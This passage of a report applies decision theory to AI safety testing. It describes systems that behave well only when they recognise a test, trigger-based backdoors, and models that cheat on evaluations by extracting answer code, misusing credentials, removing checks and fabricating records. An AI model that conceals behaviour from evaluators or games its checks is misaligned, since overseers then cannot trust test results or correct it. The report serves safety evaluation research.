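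Across four safety benchmarks, the same design lowered the average score by 7.3 points, partly because the software split up multiple-choice questions and the calls that worked on the parts usually received no answer options. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller experiment with questions about bias and truthfulness, four of five models regained between 40% and 91% of the points they had lost, and Llama 4 regained none. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, which is a possible source of bias, but the average loss was still 5.6 points without that model's results.

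In the decision model, an error rate applies to a system in a particular set-up. A developer who plans to release a system inside an agent with tools should measure the test's errors in that set-up. If the developer has measured them only for the bare model, the developer has a further reason to doubt the estimated sensitivity.

### Memorised and defective tasks

Evaluators often publish their tasks, which then end up in training data. Truong and Koyejo call this *contamination*. A contaminated score partly measures memory, and the effect on the error rates depends on the kind of test. In a test for a dangerous skill, a safe system that has memorised the answers may seem to have the skill, which lowers specificity. In a test for harmful behaviour, a dangerous system may have learned to refuse only the published prompts, which lowers sensitivity.

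The second case considerably weakens the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a system has learned to refuse 80% of a set of 520 prompts, however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 104 prompts provide any evidence. At the harm rates used earlier for a benchmark of this size, the likelihood ratio of a clean result rises from 0.77 to 0.95. A developer who reuses error rates from an older system, trained before the prompts were public, will miss this change.

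Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a system's results on published tasks with its results on similar unpublished ones, or its results on tasks written before its training data ended with those on tasks written afterwards. They can also look for surprising successes. If the statistical model gives a weak system a 5% chance of solving a hard task and the system solves it, the squared error in standard units is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, compared with an expected value of 1. A few such successes on the same task make that task suspect. This second method works worst for the strongest systems, because they are expected to solve hard tasks anyway.

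Defective tasks have the opposite effect, mainly lowering the scores of strong systems, so scores bunch together near the top. A task's answer key may be wrong, or its automatic checks may reject correct solutions. If 10% of tasks are impossible to pass, a system that would otherwise pass 20% of those tasks loses 2 percentage points, while one that would otherwise pass 95% of them loses 9.5.

With a pass mark, this bunching can make a test miss every dangerous system. Suppose the evaluator reports "danger found" when a system scores at least 90%, but 15% of the tasks reject every correct solution. No honest solver, however capable, can score above 85%, so the test would never flag one. It might still rank weaker systems correctly, so an evaluator who tried it only on those systems would have no reason to suspect a problem.

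On a sound test, systems that do well overall should also do better on each task, so a task on which stronger systems do worse may be defective and deserves inspection. Truong and Koyejo used patterns of this kind to flag tasks on nine benchmarks, and report that up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious tasks were defective. The method needs results from about 60 to 80 language models from at least ten organisations. That is feasible for a public benchmark, but few evaluators of dangerous capabilities will have so many results.

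### A model in which sensitivity varies

Fiedler's biology results show the weaknesses of two simple ways to handle these differences. Applying one system's error rates to another gave a narrow interval around a badly wrong answer. Estimating Gemma's error rates from Gemma's labels alone gave an interval too wide to use. A *hierarchical model* is a compromise. It gives each system its own sensitivity but assumes that these sensitivities vary around a common trend, so results from earlier systems still help estimate the sensitivity of a new one.

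A simple version works with the logarithm of the odds of detection, which keeps every sensitivity between 0 and 1:

log odds of detection = a + b × capability + the system's own deviation

The evaluator fits *a* and *b* to positive controls from earlier systems. If sensitivity falls as capability rises, *b* is negative. The standard deviation of the deviations, τ, measures how much sensitivity differs among equally capable systems. When *b* and τ are both zero, every system has the same sensitivity, which is the shared-calibration assumption. When τ is very large, the evaluator can learn almost nothing about the next system's sensitivity from earlier systems.

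For a new system with capability *c*, the standard deviation of the prediction is

τ × √(1 + 1 ÷ n + (c − average capability)² ÷ S)

where n is the number of earlier systems and S is the sum of their squared distances from their average capability. This version assumes that the controls measured each earlier system's sensitivity precisely. The 1 under the root is for the new system's own deviation, and 1 ÷ n for uncertainty about the height of the trend. The last part comes from uncertainty about the slope. A small error in the slope matters little near the earlier systems but grows with distance from them, so the prediction is least certain for a system more capable than any before it.

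In an invented example, five earlier systems have capability scores from 1 to 5. On the trend line, sensitivity is 0.90 at a score of 3 and its log odds fall by 0.4 per point. τ is 0.5.

| Capability of the new system | Sensitivity on the trend | 95% range | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.89 | 0.54 |

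A developer who will run a test once should use the average sensitivity. Suppose the release loss is 400 and the other figures are those of the running example, including a specificity of 0.9. The break-even sensitivity is then 0.80. A developer who assumes a sensitivity of 0.90, the typical figure for earlier systems, will release a system with a capability score of 6 after a clean result. The model's figure for that system is 0.71, which is below the break-even value, so the developer should hold it.

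The wider the range, the more the developer could learn by measuring the test's sensitivity again. Suppose the developer makes positive controls from the new system, perhaps by training copies to show the dangerous capability, and the test detects the capability in 18 of 20 independent runs. These runs alone suggest a sensitivity of 0.90. Combining them with the trend gives an average of 0.83, which is high enough to permit release after a clean result. With 200 runs instead of 20, the trend would lower the estimate less.

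These ranges are still too narrow, because they treat τ as known. Five systems give only a rough idea of how much systems differ. If the evaluator estimates τ from the same five systems, the 95% range for a capability score of 6 widens to between 0.21 and 0.96.

The evaluator also has to measure capability with a test that isn't saturated, or the strongest systems will all appear to sit at the same point on the trend. The trend itself may not hold. In Bova and colleagues' example, detection is steady up to level 6 and then collapses, because nobody had built tests for more severe dangers. A line fitted to systems below that level would predict no fall, and its error bars would be too narrow where the developer most needed them.

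## When the tested system reacts to being tested

A trend fitted to earlier systems will also fail if a new system behaves differently because it recognises the test. The dangerous system then causes the miss by behaving well whenever the situation looks like a test, whereas the faults considered so far were in the test, which was broken, too easy or built for other systems. In the influence diagram, this adds an arrow from the hidden state to the test's reliability, because only a dangerous system has danger to hide.

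A system can conceal its behaviour in this sense without planning to. If it has only learned to refuse requests that look like test questions, its results will be as clean as those of a system that reasons about who is watching.

### The concealed share

Suppose a share h of dangerous systems behave well under test. The test detects 95% of the other dangerous systems but raises an alarm for only 10% of the concealing ones, which is also its false-alarm rate for safe systems. Its overall sensitivity is

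0.95 × (1 − h) + 0.1 × h = 0.95 − 0.85h

With the prior, losses and specificity of the running example, the test is worth 7.6 − 8.5h units.

| Concealed share h | Sensitivity | Value of the test | Probability of danger after a clean result | Share of that danger that is concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 0.006 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 0.016 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.4 | 0.055 | 95% |
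| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.091 | 99% |

The test loses all its value when h reaches about 0.89, where its sensitivity falls to the break-even value of 0.19.

The last column matters at much lower values of h. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and if half of those conceal, 45 of the 50 concealing systems will test clean, compared with only two or three of the other 50 dangerous systems. Even if just one dangerous system in ten conceals, concealing systems account for two-thirds of the danger that remains after a clean result. That share rises as the test gets better at catching dangerous systems that do not react to it.

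### Why more tests of the same kind add little

With h at 0.5, the numbers are the same as for the earlier test that was equally likely to work or to be broken, so long runs of clean results again leave the probability of danger at 1 in 19. But the remedies for that test, checking it on known dangerous systems or adding a different one, may not work here. If the known systems don't conceal, the test will pass the check. And a system that recognises one test may well recognise the next, in which case the probability can't fall below 1 in 19 however many different tests the developer runs.

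After one clean result, a second test is again worth nothing if the system recognises it too. A second test with a sensitivity of 0.95 that no system recognised would be worth 4.3 units.

A long run of clean results can also be evidence of concealment. Suppose a concealing system never sets off the test, whereas safe systems still do so 10% of the time by behaving clumsily. After six clean results, the probability of danger is 0.095 and the developer should hold the system. After twenty, it is 0.31. When the test was stuck on "clean", the probability only returned to the prior, but here it rises well above it because a concealing system is more likely than a safe one to produce an unbroken run of clean results. This holds only if the false alarms come from the safe systems' behaviour, since a careless grader would raise them for a concealing system too.

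### What behaviour under test cannot show

Two papers from February 2026 address whether behaviour under test can distinguish a safe system from one that acts safely only when tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that it cannot under three assumptions: the evaluator observes behaviour in only a limited set of situations, systems can respond to cues that are more common in tests than in use, and two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

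Every test result is then equally probable for both systems, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the two stay at their prior value. The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The practical question is whether such systems can exist, so Santos-Grueiro built one.

He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to answer with the label "refuse" when it was told in its instructions that it was under evaluation, and "comply" when it was told that it was in use. It gave the right label on every new prompt. Since the model produced only labels, the experiment shows that ordinary training methods can create such a switch, but not that ordinary training tends to create one.

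The theorem covers only inputs and outputs. An evaluator who can see the model's internal activations may be able to tell the two systems apart if they reach the same answer by different computations. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools for this are good enough to give a guarantee.

The other option is to make tests hard to distinguish from use. Suppose tests and real situations are equally common, and the best possible guesser, who sees everything the system sees, identifies them correctly with probability a. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between test and use by at most 2a − 1. If the difference were larger, someone could guess correctly with probability greater than a just by watching for the behaviour. Santos-Grueiro proves a similar limit using information theory. If a is 0.62, for example, a system that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in up to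 24% of real situations. Ruling out a rare harm this way therefore requires tests that are almost indistinguishable from use.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies a system that behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains a trigger. The trigger appears in at most a fraction ε of test inputs and at least a fraction δ of real ones, and the evaluator sees only outputs. The probability that none of m random test inputs contains the trigger is at least (1 − ε)^m. If none does, the safe and unsafe systems produce the same outputs, so the evaluator must give both the same risk estimate. For at least one of them, that estimate is wrong by at least half the difference between their true risks.

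From this, Srivastava derives a minimum for the average error on the worse-estimated system:

(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is the extra loss from an input that contains the trigger. Unlike the theorem about indistinguishable systems, this result leaves some hope for ordinary testing, because (1 − ε)^m shrinks as m grows. If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000, about 3,000 random inputs give a 95% chance of meeting it. This is the rule of three again, with triggers in place of harms. But if the trigger is something that tests never contain, such as a date after release, ε is zero and no number of test inputs will help.

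Srivastava stresses that these are worst cases and do not show that typical models contain such triggers. He recommends inspecting a model's internals and monitoring it after release. But an internal probe is also an imperfect test, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

### How often systems notice a test

The formal results show that concealment is possible, so the next step is to measure how often systems recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They placed each model in a simulated AI laboratory as a research assistant and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the user and supplied the tool results.

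Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before acting. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but that may be only because the researchers could not see its reasoning and so had less text to search.

The researchers also asked the Claude models to pick which of two transcripts of ordinary programming tasks came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, not far above chance. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios as tests, often pointing to the unusually high stakes. These results imply that the researchers had removed most of the clues from the simulated tools and users, but not the clue in the task itself.

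Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does no harm if the same tasks occur in real use, since the model will be just as suspicious there. This argument is reasonable for common tasks, but less reassuring for the high-stakes situations that these tests try to imitate, which models seldom meet in real use.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage. A language-model grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed some of them and found only false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. In the decision model, such a system belongs to the concealed share, which the study does not estimate.

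Models seem to be recognising evaluations more often. During one OpenAI training run, which researchers described in September 2025, the rate at which the model's reasoning mentioned evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its safety tests, the model voiced awareness of evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

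AI developers have begun to discount results for this reason. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real emergency.

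Each of these percentages measures how often one model mentions a test. None of them estimates h, which is the share of *dangerous systems* that behave well because of a test. A model can mention a test without changing its behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real. A model can also react to a test without mentioning it.

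### Behaving differently because of a test

Comparing cases in which a model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't is a poor way to measure how suspicion affects behaviour, because an extreme scenario may make the model suspicious and also change its behaviour directly. A better method is to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a quick experiment with two Anthropic models. The task was a honeypot, built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

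Suppose an evaluator flags a model if it cheats at least once in ten independent runs. At a cheating rate of 34%, the evaluator would catch the model 98% of the time, but at 7% only 52% of the time. The experiment covered one environment and used an unrealistically blunt cue, and peralice calls the work very tentative. It is still direct evidence that a model's belief about testing can reduce a test's sensitivity, and that the size of this effect can change between versions of a model.

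An evaluator with access to a model's internals can try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look slightly too safe. But Anthropic suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users and the ordinary tests would be accurate.

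The effect also depends on what the test measures. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray and colleagues with ten mostly older models. Each model chose between two answers to everyday dilemmas, under a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models, and it also varied with the combination of model and value. A concealed share estimated for one kind of danger may therefore be wrong for another.

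Awareness can also make a system look worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text.

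Errors in this direction reduce specificity, because safe systems set off alarms in testing that they would not set off in use. In the running example, a ten-point drop in specificity means a loss of 0.9 units, about the same as from a ten-point rise in h. The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but it shows that a developer who knows a system recognised a test cannot assume the result was too favourable.

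The models mentioned evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so the two rates differed by at least 33 points for every model. In an equal mix of test and real cases, guessing "test" whenever the model mentioned evaluation, and "real" otherwise, would be right at least two-thirds of the time. By the earlier rule, the rates of other behaviour could also differ by 33 points or more, so realism alone gives little protection here.

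Anthropic's newest measure tries to count a model's awareness of being tested only when it is connected to a concrete choice. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

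This is more useful for the decision than a count of mentions, but cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about how the choices changed. A developer can't tell from the 43% figure whether to adjust the sensitivity or the specificity, or by how much. They would need the rates of misbehaviour with and without awareness on the same tasks, which are missing.

### When the system exploits the test

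Some systems react to a test by looking for a way to cheat on it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

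| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. More runs would not settle the matter, because each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on 40. If q is the probability that it would have solved a task honestly when it in fact cheated, its true success rate is

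0.3 + 0.4q

The estimate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (q = 0) and 70% if it counts as success (q = 1). Leaving those attempts out gives 50%, which assumes that the system would have done as well on them as on the rest. q is near 0 for a system that cheats only when it is stuck, but may be near 1 for one that cheats because cheating is quicker.

An evaluator could estimate q by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. METR believes the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it may change with the set-up.

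Which figure matters depends on the decision. To judge whether the system could automate AI research, the developer needs its honest success rate. If the danger is that the system will get round restrictions, the cheating is itself a positive result and should have its own node in the diagram. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's research ability was not far beyond that of other leading models, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. In the decision model, these correspond to other tests and the prior.

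METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become *more* worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This argument has the same weakness as the one about a spotless record, because better training would also reduce misbehaviour. How much more worried METR should be depends on how probable each explanation was beforehand.

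### Faults planted on purpose

To estimate the sensitivity for concealing systems, an evaluator needs examples of them. Researchers can make some by training models to misbehave only in response to a cue. Because the researchers know how many faults they planted, they can calculate the share that evaluators find without knowing the cues.

That share depends on how the fault works and on what the evaluators can see. Santos-Grueiro's model showed no sign of its second behaviour as long as its instructions used the standard wording for an evaluation. When he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of them. An evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed that something was wrong, which the standard test alone would not have revealed.

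Methods that look for planted faults inside a model have similar limits. Srivastava points out that each relies on some regularity in the fault. One method requires that inputs containing the trigger form a cluster in the model's internal activity, and another requires that small changes in the input disturb the trigger. A method can miss a fault that lacks the regularity it relies on, however many planted faults it has already found.

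Detection rates for planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to detection rates for faults that arise on their own. The rates will be too high if planted faults are cruder. For example, a model trained briefly to react to a single phrase may stop reacting when the phrase changes, whereas one that has learned to recognise tests in general may respond to many weak clues at once. The rates could also be too low, because a researcher can hide a trigger more thoroughly than ordinary training is likely to.

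Evaluators do find faults that nobody planted. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to search for failures, found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. These findings give no detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the audits missed.

Two independent audits can give a rough estimate of how many faults a system has. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are in common. The second audit found half of the first one's faults, so its detection rate is about 50% and the total is about 30. But this estimate leaves out faults that both audits miss for the same reason, and faults the system conceals are the most likely to be missed this way.

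A small error in the detection rate can change the decision. Suppose half of all dangerous systems conceal, the release loss is 1,000, and an audit detects 95% of planted concealing systems and 95% of dangerous systems that don't conceal, but also flags 10% of safe systems. If the audit detects unplanted concealing systems at the same 95% rate, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to 0.006. This is below the release threshold of 0.0099, so the developer should release the system. If the audit detects only 85% of unplanted concealing systems, its overall sensitivity is 0.90 and the probability of danger after a clean result is 0.012. This is above the threshold, so the developer should hold the system.

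## Deciding when reliability cannot be pinned down

In the audit example, the decision depended on whether the audit catches 95% or 85% of concealing systems. Tests with planted faults may never show which figure is right, but the developer still has to choose. The doubtful test used earlier is a simpler case of the same problem. Its sensitivity is 0.95 if it works and 0.1 if it is broken, and its specificity is 0.9 either way. The earlier calculations gave the two possibilities even odds, but here we assume that nobody can defend those odds or any others.

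### Three rules for the same choice

The developer can either follow the test, releasing after a clean result and holding after an alarm, or ignore it. With the running example's prior and losses, following the test has an expected loss of 0.9 from false alarms plus 10 × (1 − sensitivity) from missed dangers.

| | Loss if the test works | Loss if it is broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 1.4 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
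| Always hold | 9 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Always release | 10 | 10 | 8.6 |

Under the *worst-case rule*, the developer picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The developer therefore holds, because 9 is less than 9.9.

*Regret* is the extra loss from a choice, compared with the best choice for someone who knew whether the test works. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits the idea to Leonard Savage in 1951. Under the *minimax-regret rule*, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means following the test.

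To minimise expected loss, the developer needs to assign a probability q to the test working. Following the test then has an expected loss of 9.9 − 8.5q, which is less than 9 when q is above about 0.11. The developer only has to defend the judgment that q is above this threshold, not an exact figure.

At a release loss of 1,000, following the test gives a loss of 5.9 if the test works and 90.9 if it is broken. Holding is then the better choice under both the worst-case and minimax-regret rules, and also under expected loss unless q is above 0.96. The choice of rule matters most when the stakes are moderate.

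### What justifies each rule

The worst-case rule guarantees that the expected loss cannot exceed 9, whatever the condition of the test. That suits someone who has promised others such a limit, or who faces an opponent able to choose the worst condition. But here the developer gives up a possible saving of 7.6 to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.9, and would do so even if only one test in a million were broken. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that such rules are unreasonably pessimistic.

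The rule does not even guarantee caution about the system. If the release loss is 50, the loss is 5 from always releasing and 5.4 from following a broken test. A developer who guards only against the worst state of the test would then release every system, including those that set off the alarm.

The same paper calls minimax regret a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to form. But in this example, comparing the largest regrets of following and holding gives the same answer as assuming even odds that the test works. The rule's answer also depends on which options are available. If a third option lost 15 with a working test and 1 with a broken one, the largest regret would be 8.9 for following the test and 8 for holding. The developer would then switch to holding, even though minimax regret would not select the third option.

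Minimax regret can also recommend choosing at random. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Stoye about experiments whose measured effect may differ from the effect a planner cares about. The planner should follow the experiment if the possible difference is small compared with the experiment's precision, follow it only with some probability if the difference is larger, and ignore it if the difference is very large. In the running example, following the test with probability 0.89 and otherwise holding reduces the largest regret from 0.9 to 0.8. A health service can apply such a rule by treating a share of its patients. An AI developer could serve a share of its customers, but the harm may not shrink in proportion if one attacker with access is enough to cause it.

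Of the three rules, only expected loss takes account of how likely the test is to be broken, but the developer may invent that probability. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) calls exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". He argues that people can make coherent choices without accepting one of several theories that the data can't separate. A developer who reports a sensitivity of 0.95 because the test worked on last year's models has accepted such a theory. It is better to report both losses, 1.4 and 9.9, and the value of q at which the decision changes.

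### Keeping only the beliefs one can defend

*Conservative Bayesian inference* applies when an assessor has some of the relevant probabilities but not a complete set. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe an assessor who states only the probabilities for which there is strong evidence. Many priors are consistent with those probabilities, so the assessor applies Bayes' rule to each prior and reports the worst result.

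If the developer can defend only the claim that the doubtful test has at least a one-in-five chance of working, the worst prior sets that chance at exactly one in five. Following the test then loses 8.2, so the developer should follow it. A developer who could defend nothing about the test would have to return to the worst-case rule. The worst prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another.

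The method formalises a shortcut that engineers were already using. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes experts who gather evidence for a demanding claim, then assert a weaker one and treat it as certain. The paper shows how much weaker the second claim has to be.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, and won't say anything more. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and 1% on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next use is then

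0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

If an expert has doubt x about a claimed failure rate y, the upper bound on the failure probability is x + y − xy. So 99% confidence in a rate of 1 in 1,000 supports a bound of only about 1 in 91. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt, and even claiming a failure rate of zero with the same confidence would only lower the bound to 1 in 100. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000.

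### Whether such bounds block everything

Few AI systems could meet a standard like this, and Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative for practical use when it rests on prior beliefs alone. But the bound falls quickly with a little evidence. With 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, it starts at 0.0105, and 50 uses without a failure lower it to 0.00057. A single success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successes, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1 in 50, which adds little to the bound because its prior probability is only 1%.

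More successes bring the bound towards 1 in 2,000 but never below it, unless the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. The calculation also assumes that the uses are representative and that somebody notices every failure.

Salako and Muhammad calculate how much more evidence this caution requires. An assessor who at first treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be free of failures. An assessor who specifies only a rough outline of the same prior needs between 39,000 and 47,000. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that such answers are too pessimistic, because the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. A very pessimistic answer therefore shows that the assessor lacks evidence.

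A more practical reply is that nobody has to approve a lifetime of use at once. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a clean record supports, with self-driving vehicles as their example. In the simplest version, the assessor needs to defend only a probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 0.5, a clean record supports 95% confidence that there will be no mishap over a further period of use one fifth as long as the past use. If it is 0.92, the record supports the same confidence over a period five times as long as the past use.

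For example, a developer who starts at 0.5 and has served 100,000 conversations without a mishap could serve 20,000 more, then 24,000, and so on. The total would pass ten million after 26 such stages.

The 5% risk applies to each stage separately. Over the whole release, the chance of a mishap could approach 0.5, which is the chance that the system has a dangerous fault. Staged release limits the harm done before the developer finds the fault and stops. It works for mishaps that people can absorb one at a time. It offers little protection if the first mishap could be a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the model's weights and can't withdraw them.

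Growth in use shortens the period that a record covers. If a year's record supports five times as much further use, and the number of vehicles stays fixed, the record covers five more years. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, and the same record covers less than a year and a half more. For a service whose use doubles every two months, a record of any length would cover only about five more months.

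A record also counts for less after the system or its setting changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. The conservative confidence in its safety is 0.844 with no earlier record and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. More clean scenarios from the old setting would add little, because the confidence has almost reached a limit that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. AI developers often change both the model and who uses it, so they can't simply add the old record to the new one.

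The record also has to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They find that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Confidence in a safety case

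Before the first stage, the developer has no record of use and must argue that the system is safe enough to start. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in such an argument. They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

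Three claims support the conclusion: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day. The argument also relies on four assumptions linking the claims and the evidence, so seven components must all hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer needs to be about 99.3% confident in each component, whether the analyst multiplies the seven probabilities or adds up the seven doubts. Barrett and colleagues also try illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the three claims. Once they include their doubts about the four assumptions, multiplying gives a confidence of about 0.2 in the conclusion, and adding up the doubts gives zero.

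Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and a full safety case has many more claims. The required figure also rises with the stakes. In the running example, 95% confidence that a system is safe is enough for release, but at a release loss of 1,000 the developer needs 99%, or about 99.86% for each of seven components.

These figures depend on an argument in which every part must hold. Several separate arguments for the same claim might do better, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplying also assumes that the three claims are independent, although the same team and budget may be behind all of them. The researchers still found the exercise useful, because looking for numbers exposed doubts that the developer could then address. They suggest starting with doubts that are likely to prove justified, take little effort to investigate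 and would cause a lot of trouble if discovered late.

### Where to spend the next unit of effort

A developer who doubts a test can run it again, find out whether it works, use a different test or add safeguards. The table gives the value of each step before subtracting its cost, assuming the test has an even chance of working. The developer reruns the test or uses a different one only if the first result is clean.

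| Next step | Release loss 100 | Release loss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same test again | 0 | 0 |
| Learn whether the test works | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| Run a different test of the same quality | 1.68 | 0 |
| Add safeguards that halve the release loss | 2.4 | 0 |
| Add safeguards that cut it to a tenth | 4.65 | 3.35 |

At the lower stakes, learning whether the test works is worth only 0.45. A developer who doesn't know follows the test, which loses only 0.9 more than holding if the test is broken, and half of such tests are. At the higher stakes, a developer who doesn't know holds. Learning that the test works would justify release after a clean result, but one more doubtful test would not. Checks on systems known to be dangerous can provide most of this knowledge if those systems resemble the new one.

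Safeguards reduce the value of learning whether the test works. If they halve the release loss from 100 to 50, that information is worth only 0.2. In a 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues describe a real case from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that the reactor's protection software would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A review then found that a limit of 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a second, simpler protection system built from hardware. The regulators accepted the weaker claim.

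The Sizewell approach works best when engineers can check the safeguard separately. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a machine-learning driver with a safety system that conventional methods can verify, because this supports stronger prior beliefs. Such beliefs can greatly reduce the testing needed. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as the average American driver. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if there is 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver.

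But the three also warn that nobody can estimate how well a safety monitor works for a particular vehicle without studying the two together. An AI developer who adds a filter faces the same difficulty, because the filter may miss the same answers that the system's training fails to prevent. The table assumes the developer knows how much the safeguards reduce the loss, but finding that out requires another imperfect test.

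### Treating an unresolved test as an alarm

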